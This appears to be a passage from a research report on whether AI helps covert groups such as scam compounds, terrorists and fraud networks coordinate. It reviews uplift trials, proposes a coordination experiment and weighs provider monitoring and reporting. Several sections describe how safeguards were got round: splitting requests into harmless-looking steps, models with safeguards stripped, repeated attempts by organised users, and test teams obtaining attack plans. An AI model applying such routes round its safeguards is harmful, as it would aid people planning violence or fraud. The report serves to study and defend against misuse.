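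These findings are compatible, because a tool that makes workers more productive can increase demand for them. Suppose a forced worker costs a compound $1,000 a month and brings in $3,000, for a profit of $2,000. If AI doubles that revenue, the profit rises to $5,000, and the compound has a stronger reason to acquire more workers. Demand falls only when AI can do the job without them, or when compounds start running out of people to scam. If an AI agent brought in the same $6,000 for $100 a month, holding a person captive would make no financial sense.

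Translation software could also change who is at risk of being trafficked. The fake job advertisements have sought educated English speakers, whom the compounds need to scam people in rich countries. With good translation software, the compounds could use people who speak no English. That would widen the pool of potential trafficking victims well before automation began to shrink it.

allAfrica's *Digital Tools Fuel a New Era of Human Trafficking, UN Report Reveals* (2026) quotes the head of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime as warning that digital tools are expanding the "scope, scale and reach" of trafficking. Her remark covers social media, dating apps and encrypted messaging as well as AI, so it does not show how much AI has contributed.

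Full automation, if it comes, will probably make scam operations smaller. A compound with thousands of captives is conspicuous and needs land, guards and allies in government. A few people with software could run a similar fraud from a flat, and Amerhauser and Goodwin already find scam centres in flats, villas and small offices. Far fewer people would suffer forced labour, but the fraud itself might become harder to stop, because there would be no compound to raid and no escaped workers to describe what happened inside. The operators would still need someone to launder the money.

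### The five harms compared

The table gives an answer to each question, with the strength of the evidence in brackets. "Strong" means several well-documented cases or a large body of data support the answer. "Moderate" means the evidence is real but limited or disputed, and "weak" means the answer rests mainly on argument.

| Harm | Does it need several willing parties? | Is coordinating them the bottleneck? | Can AI supply the link or the missing people? |
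|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty biological or chemical attack | Usually a skilled team, though some dispute this (moderate) | Partly: teams must share practical skill, but gaining that skill is itself a barrier (moderate) | It can supply written expertise; whether that replaces experienced specialists is disputed (weak) |
| Simultaneous conventional attacks | Yes, usually at every site (strong) | Probably not; willing and able attackers seem scarcer (weak) | It could do part of a handler's work, but replacing attackers would also take equipment such as drones (weak) |
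| Seizure of power | Yes, as long as people staff the army and the state (strong) | Yes, mainly through trust and shared expectations (moderate) | It has no proven advantage as a link; it could replace people if states automate their forces (weak) |
| Influence operation | Often not; one operator can run many accounts (moderate) | No; reaching and persuading an audience is harder (moderate) | It can replace writers and account operators (strong), but not a ready-made audience (moderate) |
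| Industrial fraud | Yes among managers and outside specialists; many of the other workers are captives (strong) | Probably not; the networks already work together on a vast scale (moderate) | It can do a growing share of the conversations (moderate), but probably can't replace political protection (weak) |

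## How to tell real uplift from superficial help

Many of the answers about AI in the comparison of harms rest mainly on argument. Better evidence would have to distinguish uplift from help that doesn't change the outcome. Three invented cases show how easy it is to confuse the two.

### Three hard cases

Suppose two gangs that speak different languages switch from a machine translation program to a language model to translate their messages. Misunderstandings ruined three of every 100 deals with the old program, and ruin two with the model. Although the model translates every message between the gangs, it adds only one deal to the 97 they would have completed anyway, an uplift of about 1 percent. If the old program had caused no failures, the model's translations would be superficial help. They would matter much more if the old program had not been able to handle the gangs' slang.

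If a model writes a schedule for a group's joint operation and nobody follows it, the uplift is zero, even though an expert who saw only the text might give it top marks. The reason nobody followed it also matters. If the members distrust whoever sent the schedule, a stronger model that writes a better one won't help them either.

Finally, an organiser who could manage eight recruits uses a model to manage 40. The uplift depends on how many jobs get done, not how many recruits there are. If three-quarters of the recruits do their jobs in both cases, the total rises from six to 30, a fivefold uplift. But if the model's messages are so much less persuasive that only 15 percent of the 40 do their jobs, the total is still six and the model has added nothing. The uplift also depends on what the organiser could have done without AI. One who could easily have hired four trusted assistants could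 have managed the 40 anyway, so the model saves only the assistants' wages and the risk of employing more people.

To settle any of these cases, an investigator needs to know both the group's actual results and the baseline. Most published evidence on misuse provides only part of this.

### A ranking of the evidence

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the study of malicious use into three stages: plausibility (whether a system can do something harmful at all), performance (how well it does it), and observed use (whether people use it that way in practice). Judging uplift requires a finer ranking, given here from weakest to strongest.

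| Kind of evidence | What a positive result establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A model's willingness to answer | The safeguards let the request through | The answer may be wrong, or easy to find elsewhere |
| Expert ratings of a model's text | The text is accurate and detailed | Nobody has tried to act on it |
| Comparison with web search | People give better answers or write better plans with the model | A good plan is not a completed task |
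| Randomised trials that measure completed tasks | The model caused people to complete more | Volunteers and test tasks differ from criminals and crimes |
| Outcomes in the field | Real groups achieved more | Something else may have changed at the same time |

Field outcomes are the best evidence only if there is something credible to compare them with. Otherwise, a good trial is better. For example, Juelich's interviews and the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned both concern real users, but neither shows what those users would have achieved without AI.

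### Willingness and ratings

A model's refusals are easy to count, but they can change while its abilities stay the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's newest model with several safeguard settings. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, asked the model for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early version rarely refused when the separate filters that normally surround the model were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. A test that only counted refusals would have given opposite results for two versions of the same model, depending on the date and the settings.

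Refusals also depend on how people ask. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found that models rarely refused to help with a cyberattack when the request came as a series of harmless-looking steps, even though they recognised the safety concerns when asked about them separately. A high refusal rate on direct requests is therefore weak evidence that a determined user would get no help.

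Tests of a model's knowledge and skill come closer to measuring what it could contribute. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several from OpenAI's report on the model. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it worked through a simulated laboratory procedure. No human user took part in either test. That is the right way to test an AI agent that would do a job by itself, so the results bear most directly on substitution. They are weaker evidence of what a person would achieve with the model's advice.

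The largest published evaluation of help with fraud, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI, 2026), uses a method that falls between expert ratings and a comparison with web search. It tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation. Each test consisted of 12 fixed requests that followed a fraud from planning to expansion, and the study produced 20,088 responses. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses from 1 to 6 on scales that Mai and colleagues had developed with police and policy experts.

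One scale measured whether a criminal could use the response immediately, and 88.5 percent of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. The other measured whether the response gave more than a web search would, and 67.5 percent scored 1 or 2, where 2 means equivalent to basic search results.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave relatively little uplift unless users made extensive efforts to get round the safeguards. Results on the first scale support this, but those on the second leave more room for doubt. Nearly a third of responses scored above the search baseline, most of them a 3, meaning the model organised the information more efficiently than manual research would. That could be real uplift for a fraudster short of time, or it could be worth nothing, because experts judged what a search would probably find and nobody in the study did one. Mai and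 colleagues acknowledge that a measured comparison would have been stronger.

The grades largely reflected how willing a model was to help. Among models whose safeguards third parties had removed, 22.5 percent of responses scored 4 or more for immediate usefulness, compared with 5.6 percent across all models. These altered models were small, and one was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so greater ability is unlikely to explain the difference. A high grade also did not guarantee useful text, since one response about invented backstories for dating profiles scored 4 although it advised the supposed scammer to be "authentic and honest".

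### Plans and answers compared with web search

RAND, an American research institute, ran an early experiment that compared planning with a language model to planning with internet search alone (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The 12 main cells, each with three people, were spread over four scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet and two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The cells had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

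Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, half of them judging the biology and half the operation. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that strength in one area could not fully make up for weakness in the other. One cell scored 4.50 for its operation but 1.25 for its biology. Its combined score was √(4.50 × 1.25), or about 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

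Plans by cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans by cells without one (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully assist with such planning. But 12 cells is a small sample, and the reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so a modest benefit remained possible. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its cells were partly testing its safeguards. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* soon afterwards, thought the study's limits made it more useful as a guide to future research than as a definitive finding.

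A cell's membership seemed to matter much more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three cells with unusual mixes of experience to one scenario and gave all three access to a model. Two cells, whose members knew operations but little about biology or AI, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score may be inflated, because fewer experts judged the plan and it did not go through the final round of discussion, which had lowered every other plan's score by more than half a point on average. The model also contributed little to the cell's success, as its members had read the published research carefully.

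Written plans can also hide how much coordination an attack would need. One cell with a model avoided some of the hardest biology by having its imaginary attackers outsource it. The experts scored its biology at 5.50, only slightly below the 5.75 they gave the cell without a model. A real group would have had to find a supplier, judge whether the supplier was an informer and agree on terms, but a written plan may cover all of this in a single sentence.

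Models from 2025 did far better against a baseline of internet search. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Most participants (89.6 percent) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

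The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Some people evidently didn't ask for information the models could have provided, or rejected correct answers. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate what its users will achieve, and it also misses problems they run into away from the computer.

### Trials that measured completed tasks

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

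The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). People with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). They also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step.

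Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests that a large uplift from those models is unlikely, but a moderate one remains plausible. Zhang and colleagues had found that models of the same generation multiplied accuracy by 4.16. The two studies used different people and problems, so their results can't be compared exactly, but the gap suggests that much of a gain measured on screen can disappear in practical work.

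One explanation is that the novices lacked the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 made their final attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and measured against those 29, the success rate was 41 percent.

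Much of the failure therefore happened before the trial tested anyone's manual skill, and the models had often given the wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Repeating the trial could well show more uplift, although a 41 percent success rate still means many failures at the bench.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to the models' value. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source.

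Che and colleagues ran a smaller trial on cyberattacks, in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by a model and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. In a second analysis, which compared results task by task, a person with the code had an estimated 59 percent chance of doing better than a person without it, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46 to 72 percent, so that result could be chance.

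The weakest participants gained the most. Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. But Che and colleagues measured progress through an attack, and completing almost one more step matters in practice only if the attacker can also complete the remaining steps.

### Results with stronger models

Trials like these take so long that better models have already replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended. One of the trial's researchers observed in a note for METR (2026) that in-depth studies often do not fit companies' release schedules. Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from shorter tests.

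Anthropic tested how well people could plan difficult virology work with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's report, participants' plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. That is a substantial improvement, but a plan with four critical failures still doesn't work, and nobody produced a complete one. Plans made with the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so either Opus 4.6 was less helpful than its predecessor or the measure varies a lot by chance. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, Anthropic found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed.

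METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a faster kind of randomised test. Participants had eight hours to make a computer program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups had a model, so the result measures the improvement between the two models, and the gain over having no AI could be much larger. The method would transfer well to coordination, because researchers can repeat a fixed, harmless task whenever a new model appears.

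Even a large uplift in a trial does not show how much more harm would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked experts and people with strong forecasting records what a repeat of the laboratory trial would imply. Their estimate, which is informed opinion rather than a measurement, was that a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused disease outbreak.

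None of these studies tested whether a model helps a group coordinate. RAND's cells were groups, but Mouton and colleagues scored the cells' finished plans, not how well the members worked together. Mai and colleagues included an organised criminal group as one of three types of user, but it existed only in the wording of the requests. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could get outside help, which suits a study of people working alone. The experiments on lawful teams did test coordination, but the team members didn't have to keep secrets or worry about betrayal.

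### The missing experiment

Researchers could add secrecy and betrayal to a harmless game. In one possible design, played entirely online, teams of five strangers look at an invented map with ten sites, one of which hides a prize. Each member holds some of the clues, but not enough to identify the site alone. To win, the team has to agree on the right site, and its members then have to go there in a set order within one minute.

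Two rules make the game resemble covert work:

- **Leaks.** An opponent sees a random tenth of the team's messages and guesses the site. If the guess is right, the team loses. A team that names its site in five messages has a 41 percent chance that the opponent sees at least one of them (1 − 0.9^5), while a team that names it in two has a 19 percent chance.
- **Defectors.** In half of the teams, chosen at random, one member receives a private offer of a larger payment for telling the opponent the site. Everybody knows that this may happen. Before the final stage, the team may expel one member. Two members hold each clue, so an expulsion does not make the game impossible to win.

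The game involves most of the eight tasks, including agreeing on a plan, timing, sharing information and vetting. It leaves out finding partners, because the researchers put the teams together.

All teams would have a chat program, a search engine, machine translation and a shared calendar. Half the teams, again chosen at random, would also get a current language model that any member can consult. The opponent's sample has to include messages to and from the model, or the teams with the model would have a safe channel that the others lack. Comparing the two halves would measure what the model adds to ordinary tools, which is the subject of premise 4.

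The clues should be easy to understand, so that a model cannot win the game by being better at puzzles. As in the hidden-profile experiments, the difficulty should lie in combining what different people know. Researchers should also record how many clues each team shared, how often the opponent guessed correctly, and whether teams expelled defectors or loyal members. For example, a team might win more often because the model shortened its messages, but be no better at spotting defectors. That would be evidence that models help with handling information, and evidence against the claim that they help with vetting.

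Researchers should count teams that fall apart as failures, and not exclude them as some of the experiments on lawful teams did.

### How many teams it would take

The experiment has to assign whole teams at random, because the five members of each team share one result. A study with 410 people in each half has only 82 independent results per half, and treating them as 410 would make the findings look much more precise than they are.

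Suppose that 20 percent of teams win with ordinary tools and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40 percent. By convention, they accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, which also uses the average of the two success rates, 0.3. The number of teams needed in each half is:

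n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)²

The result is just over 81, which rounds up to 82. Two halves of 82 teams make 164 teams, or 820 people.

The number rises steeply if the effect is smaller or success is rarer.

| Teams that win without the model | Teams that win with it | Teams per half | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 820 |
| 20% | 30% | 294 | 2,940 |
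| 10% | 20% | 199 | 1,990 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 4,350 |

The bottom row matters because success rates can be much lower than expected, as they were in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size assuming that 18.8 percent of people would succeed without models and 40.4 percent with them, which is close to the top row. The actual rates were between 5 and 7 percent. If the game turned out to be that hard, and the model doubled a 5 percent success rate, a study with 82 teams per half would have less than a one in four chance of detecting the improvement. The researchers should therefore try the game on a few dozen teams first and adjust its difficulty until about a fifth of those without the model win.

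A sample of 820 people would be enough to detect the model's effect across all teams. Only half of the teams contain a defector, so detecting an effect of the same size in those teams alone would take 1,640 people.

Researchers could still run the smaller version in a few weeks and repeat it with each major model. If each game took two hours, 820 people would spend 1,640 hours in total. The laboratory trial would have taken its 153 participants almost 24,000 hours if they had all attended every session.

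Volunteers who could lose a few dollars will be less afraid than people who could lose their freedom, and higher payments can only partly make up for this. Wary criminals might refuse to tell a model anything, in which case the game would make the model look more useful than it is. Or they might rely on it more than volunteers do because they have no human adviser they can trust. A positive result would therefore show that models can help people coordinate despite distrust, but not how much they would help criminals. If models clearly failed to help even in this mild setting, premise 3 would be much weaker.

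### Signs in the field

If models are already helping covert groups coordinate, police, researchers and AI companies should be able to see some of the effects. But each likely sign also has an explanation that doesn't involve AI.

| Sign of uplift | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller crews achieve as much as larger ones did | The crews now buy services from outsiders, or the police have arrested some members | Count the suppliers, and see whether the crews shrank after they began using AI |
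| Groups with no earlier ties start working together | Their members met in prison or through a mutual contact, or the police have discovered an old link | Find out how the groups first made contact |
| Fewer plans fail through miscommunication | The police stop more plans early, or groups choose simpler plans | Compare equally difficult plans that reached the same stage |
| One organiser directs more recruits | A new messaging platform or higher pay has made recruiting easier | Compare completed jobs by organisers who use the same platform with and without AI |
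| Groups act sooner after first making contact | They are repeating a plan that worked before | Compare only first attempts |

Counts of failures are especially easy to misread. Suppose the police learn of 100 plans in one year. They stop 20 early through informers, and a quarter of the other 80, or 20 plans, collapse through miscommunication. The next year they learn of another 100 but have better informers and stop 60 early. If a quarter of the remaining 40 collapse through miscommunication, the count falls from 20 to 10 even though the groups communicate as badly as before.

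Comparing groups that use AI with groups that don't helps rule out general trends. If crews that adopted AI shrank from ten members to six while similar crews without it shrank from ten to eight, AI might explain two of the four lost members, because the other two would probably have gone anyway. This assumes that the crews were otherwise alike. The best-run crews may adopt AI first, and they might have shrunk faster than other crews even without it.

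Private messages can show whether anybody acted on a model's output, such as whether they followed a schedule it wrote. If messages like the Conti chats leaked from a group that had adopted AI halfway through the period they covered, researchers could compare missed payments, repeated instructions and abandoned projects before and after.

A sudden loss of access would provide another test. If a developer closes a group's accounts and the group misses deadlines or needs more people for the same work until it finds another model, AI was probably making a difference. If nothing changes, the group may have been getting only superficial help, or it may have switched to another model the same day, and investigators would have to determine which.

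## Whether using AI exposes a group

A developer can close a covert group's accounts only because it can see what the group does with them. This visibility is the main reason to doubt premise 5, that the gain from AI is not cancelled by added exposure or better defence. A group that uses a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's servers, lets one more party see its plans. An encrypted messaging app can hide messages from the company that runs it, but a hosted model's provider normally has to process requests in readable form to answer them.

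### What providers do with what they see

Providers can scan conversations for misuse and alert the police. Governments can also request data that a provider has stored. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content between January and June 2026, 620 for other user data, and 28 emergency requests.

OpenAI also contacts the authorities on its own initiative, and did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Its policy is to report an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not spelled out a target, a method and a time. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say how many led to arrests or how many dangerous users it missed. The figure therefore shows that exposure through a provider happens,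 but it can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

AI companies do not always tell the police about users they flag. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a Canadian user's account. OpenAI said in a letter to a Canadian minister that its staff reviewed and closed the account, but saw no credible and imminent planning that would justify telling the police. Eight months later the user killed five children and a teacher in Tumbler Ridge, DW reports, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

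That attacker was one person, but a group that loses its account can also carry out its plan unless somebody tells the authorities and they act.

### The phones that the FBI ran

ANOM, a brand of encrypted phone, shows how a shared tool can expose the groups that rely on it. Criminals in more than 100 countries used ANOM phones to arrange drug shipments and launder money, without knowing that the FBI ran the service. *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, compares the method to a blind carbon copy, because every message also went to a server that supplied the FBI. Distributors sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal syndicates, and agents catalogued more than 27 million messages. When the authorities revealed the operation in June 2021, they had made 800 arrests, more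 than 500 of them in the final two days. Criminal Legal News later put the total at about 1,200.

Separate groups that share a tool can all be exposed by one break-in. If 300 groups each have their own channel, and the police have an independent 5 percent chance of breaking into each one, they will expose 15 groups on average. If all 300 groups use one service with the same 5 percent risk, the average is still 15, but the police will expose either every group or none. The risk would probably rise above 5 percent, because the police would put far more effort into breaking into a service that exposes 300 groups than a channel that exposes one.

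ANOM's customers paid for special phones because they feared surveillance, and they relied on the judgement of other criminals. According to American University's account of the operation, the FBI recruited an employee of an earlier phone company as an informant and manipulated well-known criminals into making the devices popular. Demand for ANOM rose after police shut down two rival services, EncroChat and Sky Global. Buyers responded to the failure of one shared tool by moving to another, so groups may well adopt AI even where it exposes them more than it helps them.

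The FBI built ANOM to collect evidence and could assume that every user was a criminal. An AI company, by contrast, has a vast number of lawful customers, wants to keep their trust, and has to pick out the few conversations that matter. It also sees only what a group's members tell the model, while ANOM carried the messages between them. The provider would learn much more about a group that lets a model manage its schedule, payments and disputes than about one that occasionally asks for a translation.

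### How much exposure would cancel the gain

The more AI improves a plan's chance of success, the higher the added risk of exposure must be to cancel the gain. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1 + g, and using it adds an independent probability e of an exposure that ruins the plan, the two effects cancel when (1 + g)(1 − e) = 1, or e = g/(1 + g). An added risk of about 9 percent therefore cancels a 10 percent gain, while a 100 percent gain is cancelled only if the risk reaches 50 percent.

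Bacon suggested modest gains for existing groups, mostly 5 or 10 percent. If those gains applied to a plan's whole chance of success, a fairly small risk of exposure by the AI provider would cancel them out. Replacing members with AI would still help at a higher risk, because it also removes people who might talk. With the earlier figure of a 5 percent risk per member, the probability of staying hidden is about 0.60 for a plot of ten and 0.86 for a plot of three. If AI replaced seven of the ten members, the smaller group would be as likely to be discovered as the larger one only if the provider had about a 30 percent chance of exposing it.

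The eight tasks of coordination also differ in how much they require a group to reveal. Brokerage exposes a group the most, because a model can't vet or match partners unless somebody describes the people and the plan. By contrast, a model can draft a timetable without being told what the work is for.

### Groups that no single company can see

A group that runs an open-weight model has no provider to ban or report it, though the model is usually weaker. The group's conversations with the model may also remain on a computer that the police can seize, so the group still has to trade secrecy for efficiency. But the police have to find the group first, whereas a provider can notice a group that nobody suspected.

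A group that uses hosted models from several providers can also leave each one seeing only some of its activity. Boko Haram's factions used models from six companies. A question about vehicle repair might look harmless to one company even if another had seen questions about weapons from the same people. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one provider do not make society safer if others don't care.

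Providers vary a good deal. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 AI systems with hundreds of prompts that imitated people organising terrorist activity. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 60 percent failed. The leading systems are not reliable either. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

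These tests measure whether a model refuses, but premise 5 also depends on whether the provider notices. A model might answer a dangerous question while a separate system flags the account for review, or it might refuse every time without anyone checking who keeps asking.

### Testing against organised users

HSToday reports that Juelich wants developers to check whether safeguards hold against users who share methods, receive coaching and try again after a refusal. This would bring safety tests closer to the way Boko Haram worked.

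Testing a safeguard only on isolated users can be misleading. If it blocks 95 percent of attempts, a person who tries once has a 5 percent chance of getting an answer, while a group that makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95^50). But each attempt also gives the provider an opportunity to notice, and if each has a 2 percent chance of triggering a review, the chance of at least one review is 64 percent. A good test would therefore measure both how many attempts succeeded and how soon the provider connected them.

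Such tests need trained teams working for weeks, so, like the laboratory trial, they may lag behind new models. The teams would also produce a record of what defeats the safeguards, which would be dangerous if it leaked. The safeguards that Boko Haram got past may also be out of date. ASIS International notes that AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since 2024, and Juelich's study did not test the newer ones. That uncertainty is a reason to run the tests, since a company's claim that its safeguards have improved is not evidence that they would stop an organised group.

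### Sharing information between companies and governments

Even a provider that passes such tests sees only its own users. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where American intelligence agencies and leading AI companies would exchange classified and commercially sensitive information. Companies would share suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and evidence of foreign misuse. The government would tell them what real adversaries were attempting, so they could design better safeguards. The centre would also run classified tests of models, starting with biological risks.

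Hersman acknowledges several obstacles to sharing information. Competition law may discourage rivals from pooling it. Export-control law can penalise a company for passing on weapons-related findings, so staying silent is safer. Security clearances take a long time to obtain, and only American citizens would normally qualify. She suggests legal protection for companies that share in good faith, and a small core of cleared experts.

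Her privacy safeguards would also make groups harder to detect. Companies would not hand over logs that identify users, and the centre would stay separate from domestic law enforcement. Both limits protect ordinary people, but without some way to recognise the same people at two companies, the centre might learn that a type of misuse was spreading but not that six sets of accounts belonged to one group. If it did identify the group, somebody else would have to investigate. The proposal therefore seems better suited to improving safeguards against weapons of mass destruction than to exposing smugglers or fraudsters.

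Companies may also stop contributing if they never learn what their information achieved. Stephanie Crowe, who heads Australia's cyber security centre, told GovCIO Media that governments often don't tell them. Australia has tried to build trust by giving companies this feedback and by passing laws that limit the government's use of shared information to security purposes.

Existing channels include the Frontier Model Forum, which brings together the leading AI developers, and a group for sharing threat signals that GIFCT, an industry body that works against terrorism online, set up in early 2026. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) calls for regular channels between AI companies and social media platforms, researchers and people who work to prevent violence. It notes that the Forum does not specialise in terrorism and that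 niche platforms are unlikely to join formal schemes, so the weakest providers could remain outside.

The US government has also planned an information-sharing centre for AI, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as a way for companies to exchange information about AI security threats and brief the government. It was still in development in February 2026, and an official quoted in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) did not want it to duplicate private schemes. The centre is for cybersecurity, so a group that used AI to organise a kidnapping would fall outside its scope.

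### False alarms and privacy

All these arrangements depend on recognising a covert group, and requests for help with coordination are harder to recognise as malicious than requests for help with weapons. For example, a smuggler and a courier firm both need a delivery schedule. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fiction, news and fear from a conversation that is moving towards violence, but a group's list of tasks and deadlines may not mention violence at all.

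Because covert groups are rare, even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent groups. In a hypothetical example, a million teams use a model to organise their work, and 100 of them are covert groups. The detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, or 9,999 lawful teams. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged teams is a covert group. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 lawful teams.

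Better software helps more in some fields than in others. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that a new tool for finding images of child sexual abuse flagged 48 percent fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones. The same improvement in the invented example would leave about 5,250 flagged teams, of which 90 (1.7 percent) would be covert groups. Reviewers can also confirm an abusive image by looking at it, because the image itself is unlawful, but they may look at a schedule and still not know what it is for.

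Mistakes can do serious harm. In a case it cited as a success, OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. According to Rijo, the authorities accused the man of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not the accusation is true, his messages alone are a poor basis for judging what he meant.

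OpenAI has given the risk of such harm as a reason for restraint. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, quotes OpenAI's concern that unannounced police visits could cause a young person "distress". It also says that some of the roughly dozen employees who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account wanted to contact the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) recommends a law requiring providers to report clear threats, with an independent body of experts for difficult cases. It concedes that the law might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge. A legal duty would also give companies a reason to report too much, since they would face penalties for failing to report a threat but probably not for a mistaken report.

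Lowering the threshold from violent threats to suspicious coordination would increase these harms considerably. Dissidents under a repressive government also hide their membership, vet newcomers and plan in secret. A provider that treated secrecy as a warning sign would flag them along with criminals, and might report them to the government they were hiding from.

### What investigators gain

Premise 5 also fails if the authorities gain as much from AI as the groups do. Much of an investigator's work is handling information, which models do well. FBI agents had to review and translate ANOM's 27 million messages, and a current model could do a first pass far faster. Investigators can also pool material from many groups without the fear of betrayal that keeps the groups apart.

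In two cases from August 2026, OpenAI uncovered more about an organisation than its use of AI. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an OpenAI investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed research institute in Israel, with a website of copied academic work and an index that made Russia look good. OpenAI mentions building tools to investigate such operations, but does not say how much the tools contributed and how much its staff did. OpenAI also banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the criminals had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams, so OpenAI could see several parts of the business.

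Both cases are better evidence that using AI can expose a group than that AI helps investigators map one. They were also reported by the provider that discovered them, and a provider can't report cases it missed. Juelich didn't find her witnesses through a provider, and they described about two years of use that providers had not stopped. But even these witnesses could not know whether an intelligence service was reading their questions, just as ANOM's customers did not know that the FBI was reading their messages.

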